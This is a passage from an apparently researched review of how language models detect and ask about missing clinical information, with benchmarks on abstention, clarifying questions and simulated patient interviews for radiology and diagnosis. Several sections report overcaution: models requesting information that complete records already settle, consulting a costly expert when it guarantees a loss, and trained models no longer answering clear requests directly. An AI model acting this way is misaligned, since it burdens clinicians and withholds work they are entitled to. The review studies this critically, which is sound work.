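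The first result seems to conflict with the medical studies, in which models constantly answered incomplete cases. One explanation is that models can recognize a gap when asked to look for one but do not act on it when asked to diagnose. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a failure to detect uncertainty from a failure to follow the instruction to abstain. Another explanation is that Huang and colleagues obtained the results on estimating and listing missing variables from logic puzzles, in which all the rules are given, whereas a model making a diagnosis has to know for itself which facts the diagnosis depends on. Those results may therefore overstate models' ability to notice gaps in a patient's record.

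### Asking when the answer is already there

Models also request more information when they already have enough. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether they infer that something is absent when a complete source doesn't mention it. If a record is known to list all of a patient's stents and lists none, the patient has no stent. Some models treat the answer as unknown and request more information, which the benchmark counts as an "excessive ask". A radiologist would be irritated to be asked about stents, bypass grafts and other things that a complete report had already ruled out.

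Hospitals may also have to worry about models that seek help regardless of the expense or delay. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small and medium-sized open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions on general subjects. A model could answer alone or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing, but consulting the expert incurred a fee and a penalty for waiting.

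Consulting the expert gives a higher expected score only if *a* − *c* > *z*, where *a* is the expert's accuracy, *c* is the total penalty for consulting, and *z* is the chance that the model's own answer is right. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0. Consulting was therefore the worse choice whatever the model's estimate of its own accuracy, but the seven models still did so in 21 to 94% of trials.

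The problem extended beyond those seven. In a simpler version with 46 models, including some of OpenAI's GPT-6 series, 16 consulted the expert more than half the time at that cost, and many of the others seldom did.

The seven models sensibly consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but the expert's accuracy had little effect on how often they did so. When consulting was free, raising that accuracy from 60 to 95% should have increased consultations by 42 to 72 percentage points. The changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. Irrelevant wording had a larger effect in some models. Mentioning that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased consultations by up to 23 percentage points.

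The models could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers, but they chose the better action in only 59 to 69% of purely numerical problems, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose correctly in 83% or more. But adding such scores to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate. Leaving the choice to a simple program outside the model worked better. In a related test, having a program choose from the same answers raised the average score by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question.

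That result supports having clinicians calculate when a question is worthwhile and write the conclusion into the template. The experiment is not a close match for the radiologist's case, because the models bought a finished answer rather than a fact about a patient, and they ran with reasoning switched off in the main test. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a model will ask less just because its instructions mention that the radiologist is busy.

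### Training a model to ask

A model can be instructed to ask for missing information, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or trained with rewards for asking. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) tested both approaches in *When and What to Ask*, using a benchmark called AskBench. Half of the benchmark consists of 400 exam questions, a quarter of them medical, with important details removed or blurred. In an illustrative example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure, acute chest pain and certain ECG findings becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?"

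The model has up to three turns and must answer by the third. A second model plays the user and reveals a missing detail only when asked. It also grades the answer. Besides accuracy, Zhao and colleagues report how often the model obtained every listed detail before answering, and how often it asked another question after it had them all.

| Model | Correct | Obtained every detail | Asked after it had them all |
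|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Baseline with a prompt to ask first | 49% | 50% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to ask | 62% | 68% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to correct false claims | 62% | 81% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the answers right while rarely obtaining the missing details, another example of accuracy concealing a failure to ask. However, not every missing detail was relevant to the decision. The list for the chest pain example includes the patient's age, which might not matter if the ECG clearly showed a heart attack. A check of 50 questions also found a few lists with details that were not strictly decisive, so the models may sometimes have been right not to ask.

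During reward-based training, Qwen lost 2 points for answering early and 0.8 for asking a question that addressed none of the missing details. It gained up to 1 point for a question that addressed them all. It also gained 1 point for a correct final answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. All the training questions were flawed, so the model had no practice at recognizing a complete question and answering it immediately.

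This probably explains the results of another test, which mixed vague and clear requests. Training the model to ask raised the share of vague requests it asked about from 65% to 94%, but lowered the share of clear requests it answered directly from 100% to 62.5%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about eight clear requests, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe the drop as a more conservative bias that developers can adjust to suit the burden of asking.

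Hospitals should include plenty of complete reports in the examples they use to train or test an assistant. An assistant that has only seen reports with missing facts may learn to ask for more information every time.

You et al. found a different side effect of training. After training, three models lost 59 to 87% fewer points through poor choices about consulting, but they also became less consistent, more often making different choices when offers had the same expected score.

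### Better instructions and the balance of errors

An instruction to be more careful can reduce missed questions in two ways. It can help the model recognize incomplete cases, or it can make the model hold back more often in all cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a measure that distinguishes them. Let *H* be the share of insufficient cases in which the model holds back, and *F* the share of sufficient cases in which it does so. Then

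*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that holds back equally often in both kinds of case has a *d*′ of 0. One that holds back in 90% of the insufficient cases and 10% of the sufficient ones has a *d*′ of about 2.6.

In the Safe-Psych test with complete notes, GPT-5.4 abstained in 30% of the insufficient cases and 14% of the sufficient ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.5. Mistral Small 3.1 abstained in 76% and 58%, which also gives a *d*′ of about 0.5. Mistral looks much safer if one counts only the insufficient cases where a model failed to abstain, but it abstained more in both kinds of case and was no better than GPT-5.4 at telling them apart. Presacan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prompts, which in their experiments mostly replaced premature diagnoses with missing ones.

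The best contrary evidence comes from Handler and colleagues, whose safety prompt told models to abstain when uncertain, ask when context was missing, and refer urgent cases to care. On exam questions with no correct option, the prompt cut the average rate of wrong answers from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost an average of only 1 percentage point of accuracy on intact questions. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most on the questions with no correct option but lost noticeably more accuracy on the intact ones.

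The same prompt had less effect in conversations, where it reduced premature guidance by 4 to 8 percentage points. It did not make the models more hesitant when they had enough context. They asked for clarification or referred the user to care in 3.5% of those conversations with and without the prompt.

The two sets of results are compatible. Making a model more cautious reduces missed questions with few side effects if the model can easily distinguish complete cases from incomplete ones. Otherwise, it also asks more questions about complete cases. Complete and incomplete psychiatric notes are probably harder to tell apart, since even the two psychiatrists disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient in nearly 10% of the notes.

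The wording of the instruction should therefore matter most when it makes missing information easier to notice. If the instruction is "Ask if you are uncertain", the model must work out what is missing, which MT-InfoSeek suggests is a weak point. The model only has to check the report for one fact if the instruction is "Ask if the report does not state whether the chest pain is stable or acute". The Bonn template has one instruction of each kind, and the specific one is likely to be more reliable, although the pilot did not test this.

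Naming the fact does not help if the rule itself requires needless questions, but the hospital can correct the rule. To test how well the model follows the rule, the hospital could take reports that state the type of pain, delete that detail from half of them, and run the whole set with and without the sentence. If the sentence works, the model should ask questions more often about the altered reports and still rarely ask about the intact ones.

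## Whether the questions models ask improve their answers

A model that asks for missing information may still answer no better than one that guesses. To benefit from asking, it has to choose a useful question, use the reply and stop asking at the right point. A model can do one of these well and another badly. For example, an assistant could ask the radiologist about the chest pain, be told it is acute and still give the advice for stable pain. Or it could apply the reply correctly but then ask an unnecessary question about stents.

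Users' impressions don't reliably show whether questions helped. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, even though they accepted more faulty answers unchanged.

Researchers mostly measure accuracy in simulated interviews. They take a written case with a known answer and show the model only the opening, such as the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second program plays the patient and reveals other facts in reply to the model's questions.

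### An early test in which asking lowered accuracy

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into interviews of this kind. The simulated patient replied with facts from the record, and the model then picked one of the listed answers. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now very old, but the study is still useful for seeing how asking can go wrong.

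When the prompt simply allowed models to either ask or answer, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered immediately from the same opening information. GPT-3.5, for example, fell from 45.6% correct to 42.2%. In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for facts that the record did not contain.

The researchers then removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's interviews, rewrote the remaining exchanges as a paragraph and had the model answer again. Its accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than with the original interviews and 2.3 points higher than when it answered without asking questions. So the model had obtained some useful information by asking, but used it badly when it was scattered through a conversation.

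Having the model estimate its confidence before each turn helped more. In the best version, the model wrote its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times and asked another question if the average was too low. GPT-3.5 then got 50.2% right, compared with 55.8% when it had the full record from the start. Asking questions this way closed roughly half of the gap in accuracy between having only the opening information and having the full record. The 50.2% is probably a little high, because Li and colleagues tried several confidence thresholds and reported the best result.

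Writing down the reasons mainly improved the questions, rather than the decision about when to ask. In one example, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine.

### Choosing the question that should reduce uncertainty most

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, describe a system that chooses each question by calculation. It repeats four steps:

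1. A language model lists five possible diagnoses, with a confidence score for each.
2. The model writes several questions. Most are meant to rule out the leading diagnosis in favor of one of the others, and one looks for diagnoses that are not on the list.
3. For each question, the model redoes the list twice, once assuming the patient says yes and once assuming no. The system asks the question with the best score, which depends largely on how much the answer should reduce uncertainty.
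4. After the reply, the system updates the probability of each diagnosis with Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier probability with how well the diagnosis fits the new evidence.

MedClarify stops after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis exceeds 97% or is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next one.

The system measures uncertainty as entropy. For diagnoses with probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the entropy in bits is

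*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

It is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 50% chance of an acute coronary syndrome, a 25% chance of a clot in the lungs and a 25% chance of an inflamed pancreas. (These numbers are invented.) The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Now compare two questions, each of which perfectly separates one diagnosis from the other two:

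| A "yes" means | Entropy after yes | Entropy after no | Expected drop | Drop if yes and no count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clot in the lungs | 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The first question has a 50% chance of settling the diagnosis, so the expected entropy falls from 1.5 to 0.5 bits. The second has only a 25% chance. Otherwise, it leaves two diagnoses with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The expected entropy after the second question is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the first question is better.

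MedClarify's entropy formula would rank them in the opposite order, because it gives yes and no equal weight however likely each one is. This favors questions with an unlikely but decisive answer. It may have little effect on the system's choices, because entropy makes up only half of the score. The other half rewards questions whose two answers point to unrelated kinds of disease, and questions that keep a range of diagnoses open.

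Entropy also doesn't measure harm. A 20% chance of acute pain is 0.72 bits of uncertainty whether the scan is category 0 or category 3, but in the earlier example the value of information was 100 times higher for category 3.

### What the 27-point gain measures

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify, using Llama 3.3 70B, on 469 cases from three collections. It started with only the patient's demographics and main symptom. Averaged over the collections, it got 43.5% of the diagnoses right, 26.9 percentage points more than a single-shot baseline.

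That baseline had to give a diagnosis from the same few facts without asking anything, so the 26.9 points include the benefit of receiving more information. When the same model asked up to ten questions without the calculation, it got 37.8% right. Ordinary questions therefore account for about 21 of the points, and MedClarify adds the other 5.7. Those 5.7 points may not come entirely from better questions, because the running probabilities could also help the system use the answers.

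In one published example, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. The ordinary version asked mostly about his heart and lungs and wrongly diagnosed an acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas. Both asked ten questions, which was typical. MedClarify averaged 9.0 questions per case and the ordinary version 9.8, so the rule for stopping early did not save much time.

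The simulated patient also had the full case description, including laboratory and imaging results, and gave one clear fact per question. In cases from one collection where the researchers hid only the imaging results, MedClarify was 22.8 points more accurate than the ordinary version. A real patient may not have had a scan, or may not know what it showed.

The advantage of calculated questions may also be smaller for stronger models. On one of the three collections, MedClarify raised Llama's accuracy by 4.9 points over ordinary questioning but GPT-5.1's by only 2.3.

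### Whether chosen questions beat random ones

If a model is good at choosing questions, the facts it asks for should help more than facts picked at random. Yang and Wu tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which models could diagnose, ask or defer. Each of the 50 synthetic cases was presented with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the evidence revealed, giving 200 states. If a model asked, it saw a list of the hidden items without their values and picked one. It then received that item's recorded value and had to either diagnose or defer.

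The models differed in how soon they gave a diagnosis. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave one in 92% of cases when it had three-quarters of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra deferred more often than Gemini. Qwen 3.8 27B asked a question in 80% of cases at the lowest level of evidence. Some of this variation may come from the settings, since GPT ran with reasoning switched off and the other two used their providers' defaults.

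The comparison with random questions included only Qwen. In 105 states, Qwen asked a question while some information was still hidden. It then diagnosed correctly in 43.8% of these states after seeing the item it had chosen and in 38.1% after seeing a random item. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in favor of random items to 14 points in favor of chosen ones.

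Qwen gave 71 diagnoses after its own questions and 60 after random ones, a net increase of six right diagnoses and five wrong ones. The facts it chose to ask for seem to have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

This was a demanding comparison because every item on the list came from the patient's own record. Even a random pick revealed something about the case, and in 24 of the 105 states it matched Qwen's choice. A model that must write its own question could easily do worse than a random pick from such a list.

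Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen did better with permission to ask and defer than with a simple choice between diagnosing and abstaining. Their percentages correspond to these totals:

| Outcome in 200 states | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. It also correctly diagnosed 15 cases on which it had previously abstained. The totals imply that, of the 14 cases it no longer got wrong, it diagnosed only one correctly and deferred on the other 13. They also imply that it made at least 12 new mistakes, which is why the number of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

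This poor result is partly due to the test's rules, which ended a case without a diagnosis if Qwen asked a question when the record was already complete. This happened in 25 of the 50 complete cases. An assistant that falls back on a default when nobody can answer would still have diagnosed some of those cases. Deferral may also have been right in some cases, but the data include no reference standard for when a clinician should take over.

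### Long interviews that miss the important facts

Letting models ask more than one question may not be enough. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 20 turns in simulated consultations based on 1,387 exam and journal cases. All 15 models were still less accurate after an interview than when they received the complete record, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67% with the complete record and 32% after an interview.

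When the researchers varied the maximum number of turns, accuracy generally leveled off after 6 to 12. Between 90 and 99% of the models' questions were relevant, but the models obtained only 10 to 37% of the recorded information. A question can be relevant to chest pain without helping to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses.

Physicians interviewed the same simulated patient more effectively than models did. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians averaged 48% correct in about 7 turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12. The group of physicians was small. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

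Mohamed and colleagues also examined 943 failed consultations by three models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. More often, in 40%, it obtained enough evidence but still hedged or suggested a general workup. In 13%, it gave a label that was too broad.

Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, separate the two abilities with a benchmark called EviMed. They split each case into single facts and calculate the information coverage rate, the share of relevant facts that the model obtains before its diagnosis.

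Models that obtained more of the facts did not always diagnose more accurately. On cases adapted from US medical exams, GPT-5 obtained 31% of the facts and diagnosed 78% of patients correctly, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B obtained 44% of the facts and diagnosed 43% correctly. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 diagnosed more accurately but obtained hardly any more facts.

Long and colleagues built a system in which one model asks the questions and another proposes a diagnosis, checks whether the evidence supports it, and sends back a list of missing information. Average accuracy was 58% when Qwen2.5 7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini did the rest, 52% when GPT-5-mini did everything, and 27% when the two models swapped roles.

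The coverage rate counts every relevant fact equally, which is a limitation for scan reports. An assistant that asked only about the chest pain would score badly, even if the advice depended only on that fact.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) examined which facts the models were missing. The main experiment used 181 cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record. (The model is named as DeepSeek V3.2 in the paper's appendix but as GPT-5.5 in its main text.) After three requests for information, the model was right in 33% of cases. In another condition, it first saw the whole record, without the diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. With the top three, it was right in 74% of cases.

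Some of this gap is unavoidable, since it is easier to pick out a revealing test result after seeing it. But the model also wasted many requests. Only 59% produced a new fact, while 25% repeated something it already had and 16% matched nothing in the record. Letting the model choose from a menu instead of writing its own requests made no difference to its accuracy after three requests.

The model could often use an important fact when it was given one. Ling took cases the model had misdiagnosed and added either the highest-ranked fact it had missed or a comparison fact from the same record. Adding the missed fact corrected the diagnosis more often than adding the comparison fact, by 39 percentage points. In this test, at least, a large part of the model's difficulty was choosing what to ask.

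Ling's results also show a risk in choosing questions by entropy, because entropy could also fall when the model became more certain of a wrong diagnosis.

### Knowing when to stop

A confidence score of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system that represents the two situations differently, so it can keep asking questions when it lacks evidence.

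It does this by assigning some of its belief to groups of possibilities. For a report with few clues about the chest pain, it might assign 0.2 to "acute", 0.1 to "stable" and the remaining 0.7 to "either". To get ordinary probabilities, it divides the 0.7 equally between the two, which makes acute pain 55% likely. The system builds these beliefs from medical textbooks and the user's answers. It first chooses questions that should reduce the belief assigned to broad groups, then questions that distinguish between the remaining specific possibilities. It stops when one possibility reaches 85%, and gives no answer if none has done so after 15 turns.

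The researchers compared it with other methods on medical exam questions, using GPT-5 nano:

| Method | Correct | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself whether to ask or answer | 41.6% | 2.1 |
| Confidence ratings, as in MediQ | 59.1% | 10.7 |
| Expected information gain with ordinary probabilities | 67.5% | 8.3 |
| InfoGatherer | 69.3% | 7.4 |

When the model decided when to stop asking, it usually stopped far too early. Confidence ratings made it continue, but it took more turns than the two calculated methods and was less accurate. The evidence that representing ignorance separately helps is weak, since the 1.8-point advantage over ordinary probabilities could easily be chance. The textbooks didn't clearly help in medicine either, since accuracy was higher, at 74.6%, in a version of *INFOGATHERER* that used a reference document written by the model itself.

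### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether questions help, mainly because they use different baselines. For their headline figure, Wong and colleagues compare interviewing the patient with answering from almost no information, while MedRoundsQA and EviMed compare interviews with having the complete record. The same interview can look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline. For example, MedClarify's 43.5% is 27 points above the single-shot baseline but 2 points below the same model's result with complete cases.

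The format of the final answer also affects how much questions can help. MediQ supplied a list of possible answers, and GPT-3.5 got 36.7% right from the question and the list alone, with no information about the patient. Questions therefore had less potential to improve accuracy there than in MedClarify's tests, where the model had to name the disease. Mohamed and colleagues found that removing the answer options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points.

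How the model asks could also affect the results. Yang and Wu's models picked an item from a list, while most of the others wrote their own questions. Ling's menu experiment suggests that this is not the main reason the results differ.

Simulated patients vary in how easy they are to interview. MedClarify's patient gave direct answers, whereas Mohamed and colleagues varied how patients expressed the same facts. Models were about 7 to 8 points less accurate with the least educated patients than with the most educated. In one example, a patient with heart failure talked vaguely about eating too much salt, and the model diagnosed a digestive problem. When a better-informed version of the patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness when lying down and correctly diagnosed heart failure.

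The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Terra. Newer models may well conduct better interviews, but a higher score on complete cases is not enough to show that they do. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2 on four of the five EviMed sources when the models were given complete cases, but less accurate on four of the five after an interview.

### From an open interview to one question

Asking whether chest pain is stable or acute is much easier than conducting an open interview. The template specifies what to ask, there are usually only two possible answers, and the consensus document sets out the advice for each. The accuracy losses in MedRoundsQA therefore probably overstate the difficulty for the Bonn assistant. MedClarify's 27-point improvement is also a poor estimate of the benefit, because the benefit depends on how often the advice would have been wrong without the question.

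The most directly applicable risk is that the model may not use the answer properly. In the MediQ experiment, accuracy improved when the researchers moved the answers out of the conversation and into a paragraph. Software could do something similar by adding the line "Chest pain: acute" to the top of the report and rerunning the classification from the start. The evidence comes from GPT-3.5, so newer models may not need this, but it is an easy precaution.

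A hospital can check this by giving the assistant the same 60% narrowing three times: with "acute" in the original report, with "acute" as the answer to a question, and with "stable" as the answer. The category should be 3 every time. The advice should be the same in the first two versions and should leave out admission in the third. If the advice is right when the word is in the report but wrong when it comes as an answer, better questions won't solve the problem.

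The hospital should also check which questions the assistant asks. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* includes a scheme for grading questions from 0 to 5 on five scales, including how serious the gap is, whether the source contains the answer and whether the record already covers it. On the seriousness scale, a 4 is for a gap that affects correctness but not safety, such as "acute vs. chronic". A hospital might reasonably give the chest pain question a 5 for a category 3 scan, since the answer affects whether the doctor considers admission.

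Getting the assistant to stop asking questions mostly requires a written rule. Qwen requested more information about complete cases, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the model. For most reports, the assistant should give its result as soon as the type of pain is clear. For a category 2 report on a patient with acute pain, the template could allow one further question, about troponin.

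## Who can supply the missing information

A radiologist who has to decide whether a patient's condition is stable or acute can check the patient's record or the imaging request from the doctor who ordered the scan. If neither has the answer, the radiologist can phone that doctor or ask the patient, who has often gone home or back to the ward by the time anyone reads the images. The record and the request are the quickest to check, but they often lack the needed information or are out of date.

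### What imaging requests leave out

Larson (2025), in *Assessing completeness of clinical histories accompanying imaging orders*, used a language model to check 48,942 imaging requests from Stanford's emergency department for five elements: the relevant past history, what the problem is, when it began, where it is, and what the doctor suspects. Only 26.2% of the requests had all five. Timing, the element most relevant to telling stable pain from acute pain, appeared in 48.5% of all requests and 57.5% of CT requests.

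These figures are low even though the order form had prompted doctors for most of this information since 2018. Its comment field opened with the words "what, when, where, concern for", which doctors could delete. The model's mistakes are unlikely to explain the result, since it correctly judged whether the timing was present in 96% of 300 test requests.

*Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm* (El Hajjami, Bouktib and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem at a hospital in Marrakech, Morocco. Of the 400 requests audited, only 67% gave the clinical purpose of the examination, and 35% mentioned earlier imaging.

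Hospitals can improve their requests. Larson cites a children's radiology department where a dedicated project raised the share of requests that included the "what", "when" and "where" from 38% to 92%, although such gains have been hard to sustain. If a request includes the type of pain, the assistant doesn't have to ask for it.

### What the history adds to a reading

Castillo, Steffens and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (2020). Most of the studies had radiologists read the same images with and without clinical information. The review concluded that clinical information makes reports more accurate and relevant and radiologists more confident, with little effect on reading time. A later review, covered by Radiology Business, found better performance with the patient's clinical history in 15 of 22 studies.

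The size of the benefit varies. In a 1997 experiment cited in *Radiology reporting*, five experienced radiologists read plain X-rays with 77% accuracy without clinical information and 80% with it. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports a larger gain, from 77% to 87%, for three radiologists looking for tumors on CT scans. The radiologist with one year's experience improved by 16 percentage points, and the one with 15 years' experience by 7.

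Castillo and colleagues found only a few measurements of confidence and time. Seven readers of foot X-rays were slightly more confident (8.4 instead of 8.1) and slightly faster (50 seconds per case instead of 53) when they had a drawing of where it hurt. In another study, reading the history added 6.5 seconds to each chest X-ray and did not significantly change accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* describes a review of more than 800 emergency cases that did not show harm from poor histories, which surprised the radiologists who ran it.

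When the reader gets the history also matters. In one of the reviewed experiments, nine readers of children's X-rays scored 0.745 for accuracy if they saw the history first, 0.693 if they saw it after looking at the images, and 0.675 if they never saw it. The last two scores did not differ significantly. The Bonn assistant asks about the pain after the radiologist has read the scan and written the report. The answer can still correct the advice, but it probably comes too late to help the radiologist notice anything on the images.

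### Whether history biases the reader

Some radiologists worry that a reader who expects disease will find it, and there is evidence for this. In a study of children's chest X-rays that Castillo and colleagues include, readers saw significantly more signs of disease on borderline normal images if the history suggested that the child was ill. In another, two readers reported on each of 50 CT scans, first without the request and then with it. Ten reports became more accurate, but among five cases where the request was wrong, three reports became less accurate.

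Both reviews found that history helps more often than it harms. That is a good reason to give it to radiologists, but it doesn't help a patient whose request contains wrong information. *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (2021) recommends that readers, especially novices, learn how history can bias them.

An assistant can avoid much of the problem because the CAD-RADS category does not depend on the type of pain. Software could have the model assign the category from the findings alone and add the chest pain context only when it writes the advice. This seems worth doing because some models in Tarkowski and colleagues' test changed the category depending on whether the user was a radiologist or a cardiologist.

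### Filling in the request from the record

Several research groups have had language models write the clinical history for a scan from the notes in the patient's record. In a study from the University of California, San Francisco, 20 radiologists rated these histories against those written by the referring clinicians. According to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's histories got the top rating for comprehensiveness 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the clinicians' histories. They got the top rating for factual accuracy 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the clinicians'.

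Radiologists in Toronto also preferred model-written histories for cancer scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs help improve oncologic imaging interpretation*. In June 2026, a team in St. Louis published a system that compiles cancer histories without special training of the model. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* reports that the results depended on the model and that GPT-5-mini produced the most complete histories.

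In the example of the 60% narrowing, this kind of software could make the question unnecessary by adding a line such as "Acute chest pain, emergency note, today 7:40" to the report before the radiologist opens the case.

But the search could also return outdated information, like the March clinic letter in the earlier example. "Stable angina" can stay on a patient's list of diagnoses for years, even after the pain has started to occur at rest. If the assistant relied on that entry, it would not ask the radiologist the question that might have exposed the mistake.

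An old note can still show that a patient had a bypass operation, but its description of pain goes out of date. The software should therefore take the type of pain only from notes about the current episode and treat older descriptions as background. Even a recent note may contain an outdated description, because doctors sometimes copy old text into new notes. If the software finds no current description, it should treat the type of pain as still missing.

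Larson also argues against relying on the record alone because a doctor who writes a short history for a scan selects what is relevant and asks a specific question, which the rest of the record often can't convey. That question can strongly affect what gets reported. In one experiment in Castillo and colleagues' review, readers of neck MRI scans described a particular abnormality in every case where the request asked about it, and in none where it didn't.

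### What the record contains about chest pain

Retrieval can't find a fact that nobody wrote down. *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification of patients* (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how often facts go unrecorded for patients with chest pain. It studied 1,000 patients at a Stockholm emergency department who were stable and whose first tests had not settled the diagnosis, which is roughly the group for whom coronary CT angiography (CCTA) is an option.

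The patients answered questions on a tablet running CLEOS, a program that chooses its questions by fixed rules, not with a language model. Research staff then searched the doctors' notes for the same facts. The table shows two of them, the second of which is close to what the Bonn assistant needs to know:

| | Known coronary disease | Worsening angina |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in the doctors' notes | 545 | 694 |
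| No answer from the tablet | 149 | 234 |
| Answers in both | 385 | 209 |
| The two answers disagree | 15 (4%) | 42 (20%) |

So the notes were fairly reliable when they mentioned a long-standing diagnosis, but much less reliable about what the pain was like. Some of the omissions may be harmless, because doctors don't always write down a symptom that the patient denied. The study also had no independent check on which source was right when they disagreed.

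Even so, the disagreements are large enough to affect the assistant's default. In 159 cases where the patient had also answered on the tablet, the notes indicated that the angina was not worsening, but in 24 of those (15%) the patient had reported that it was. With the invented losses from the earlier example, the assistant should assume acute pain once its probability exceeds about 9%. If the patients were right, a note that the pain is not worsening would not justify the advice for stable pain in a group like this.

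Asking patients has drawbacks too. Collecting the facts for a standard risk score took a median of 23 minutes, though a single question about the pain would take far less. The study excluded people who could not read Swedish or use a tablet. *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* describes an older test of a similar program, in which several patients whose doctors recorded chest pain chose "heart problems" or "breathing problems" from the menus instead. The program failed to report angina in two patients.

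### When people ask a language model themselves

In hospital, a clinician can notice that an answer doesn't fit. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how people use LLMs without a clinician. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants named the conditions they were considering and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

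When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

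In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average. So roughly 26 percentage points of the first gap arose during the conversations, and at least 34 more arose between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Details that users left out can explain only part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations, a model gave too much weight to an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia", or added wrong suggestions to a correct answer after the user supplied more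 details.

The second loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at choosing correct conditions from the models' suggestions.

Missing details therefore probably account for less than half of the gap. The estimate is rough, because users could name a condition the model had not mentioned, and missing details may also have made the model's suggestions less focused. The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but a patient still has to understand the answer and act on it. For chest pain, giving one clear instruction instead of a list of possibilities would probably help.

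### History-taking assistants with real patients

An assistant can also question the patient before an appointment and pass the answers to the doctor. The largest trial of this, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), included 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, took a history and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients in the control group went straight to the specialist, who saw only their age and sex beforehand.

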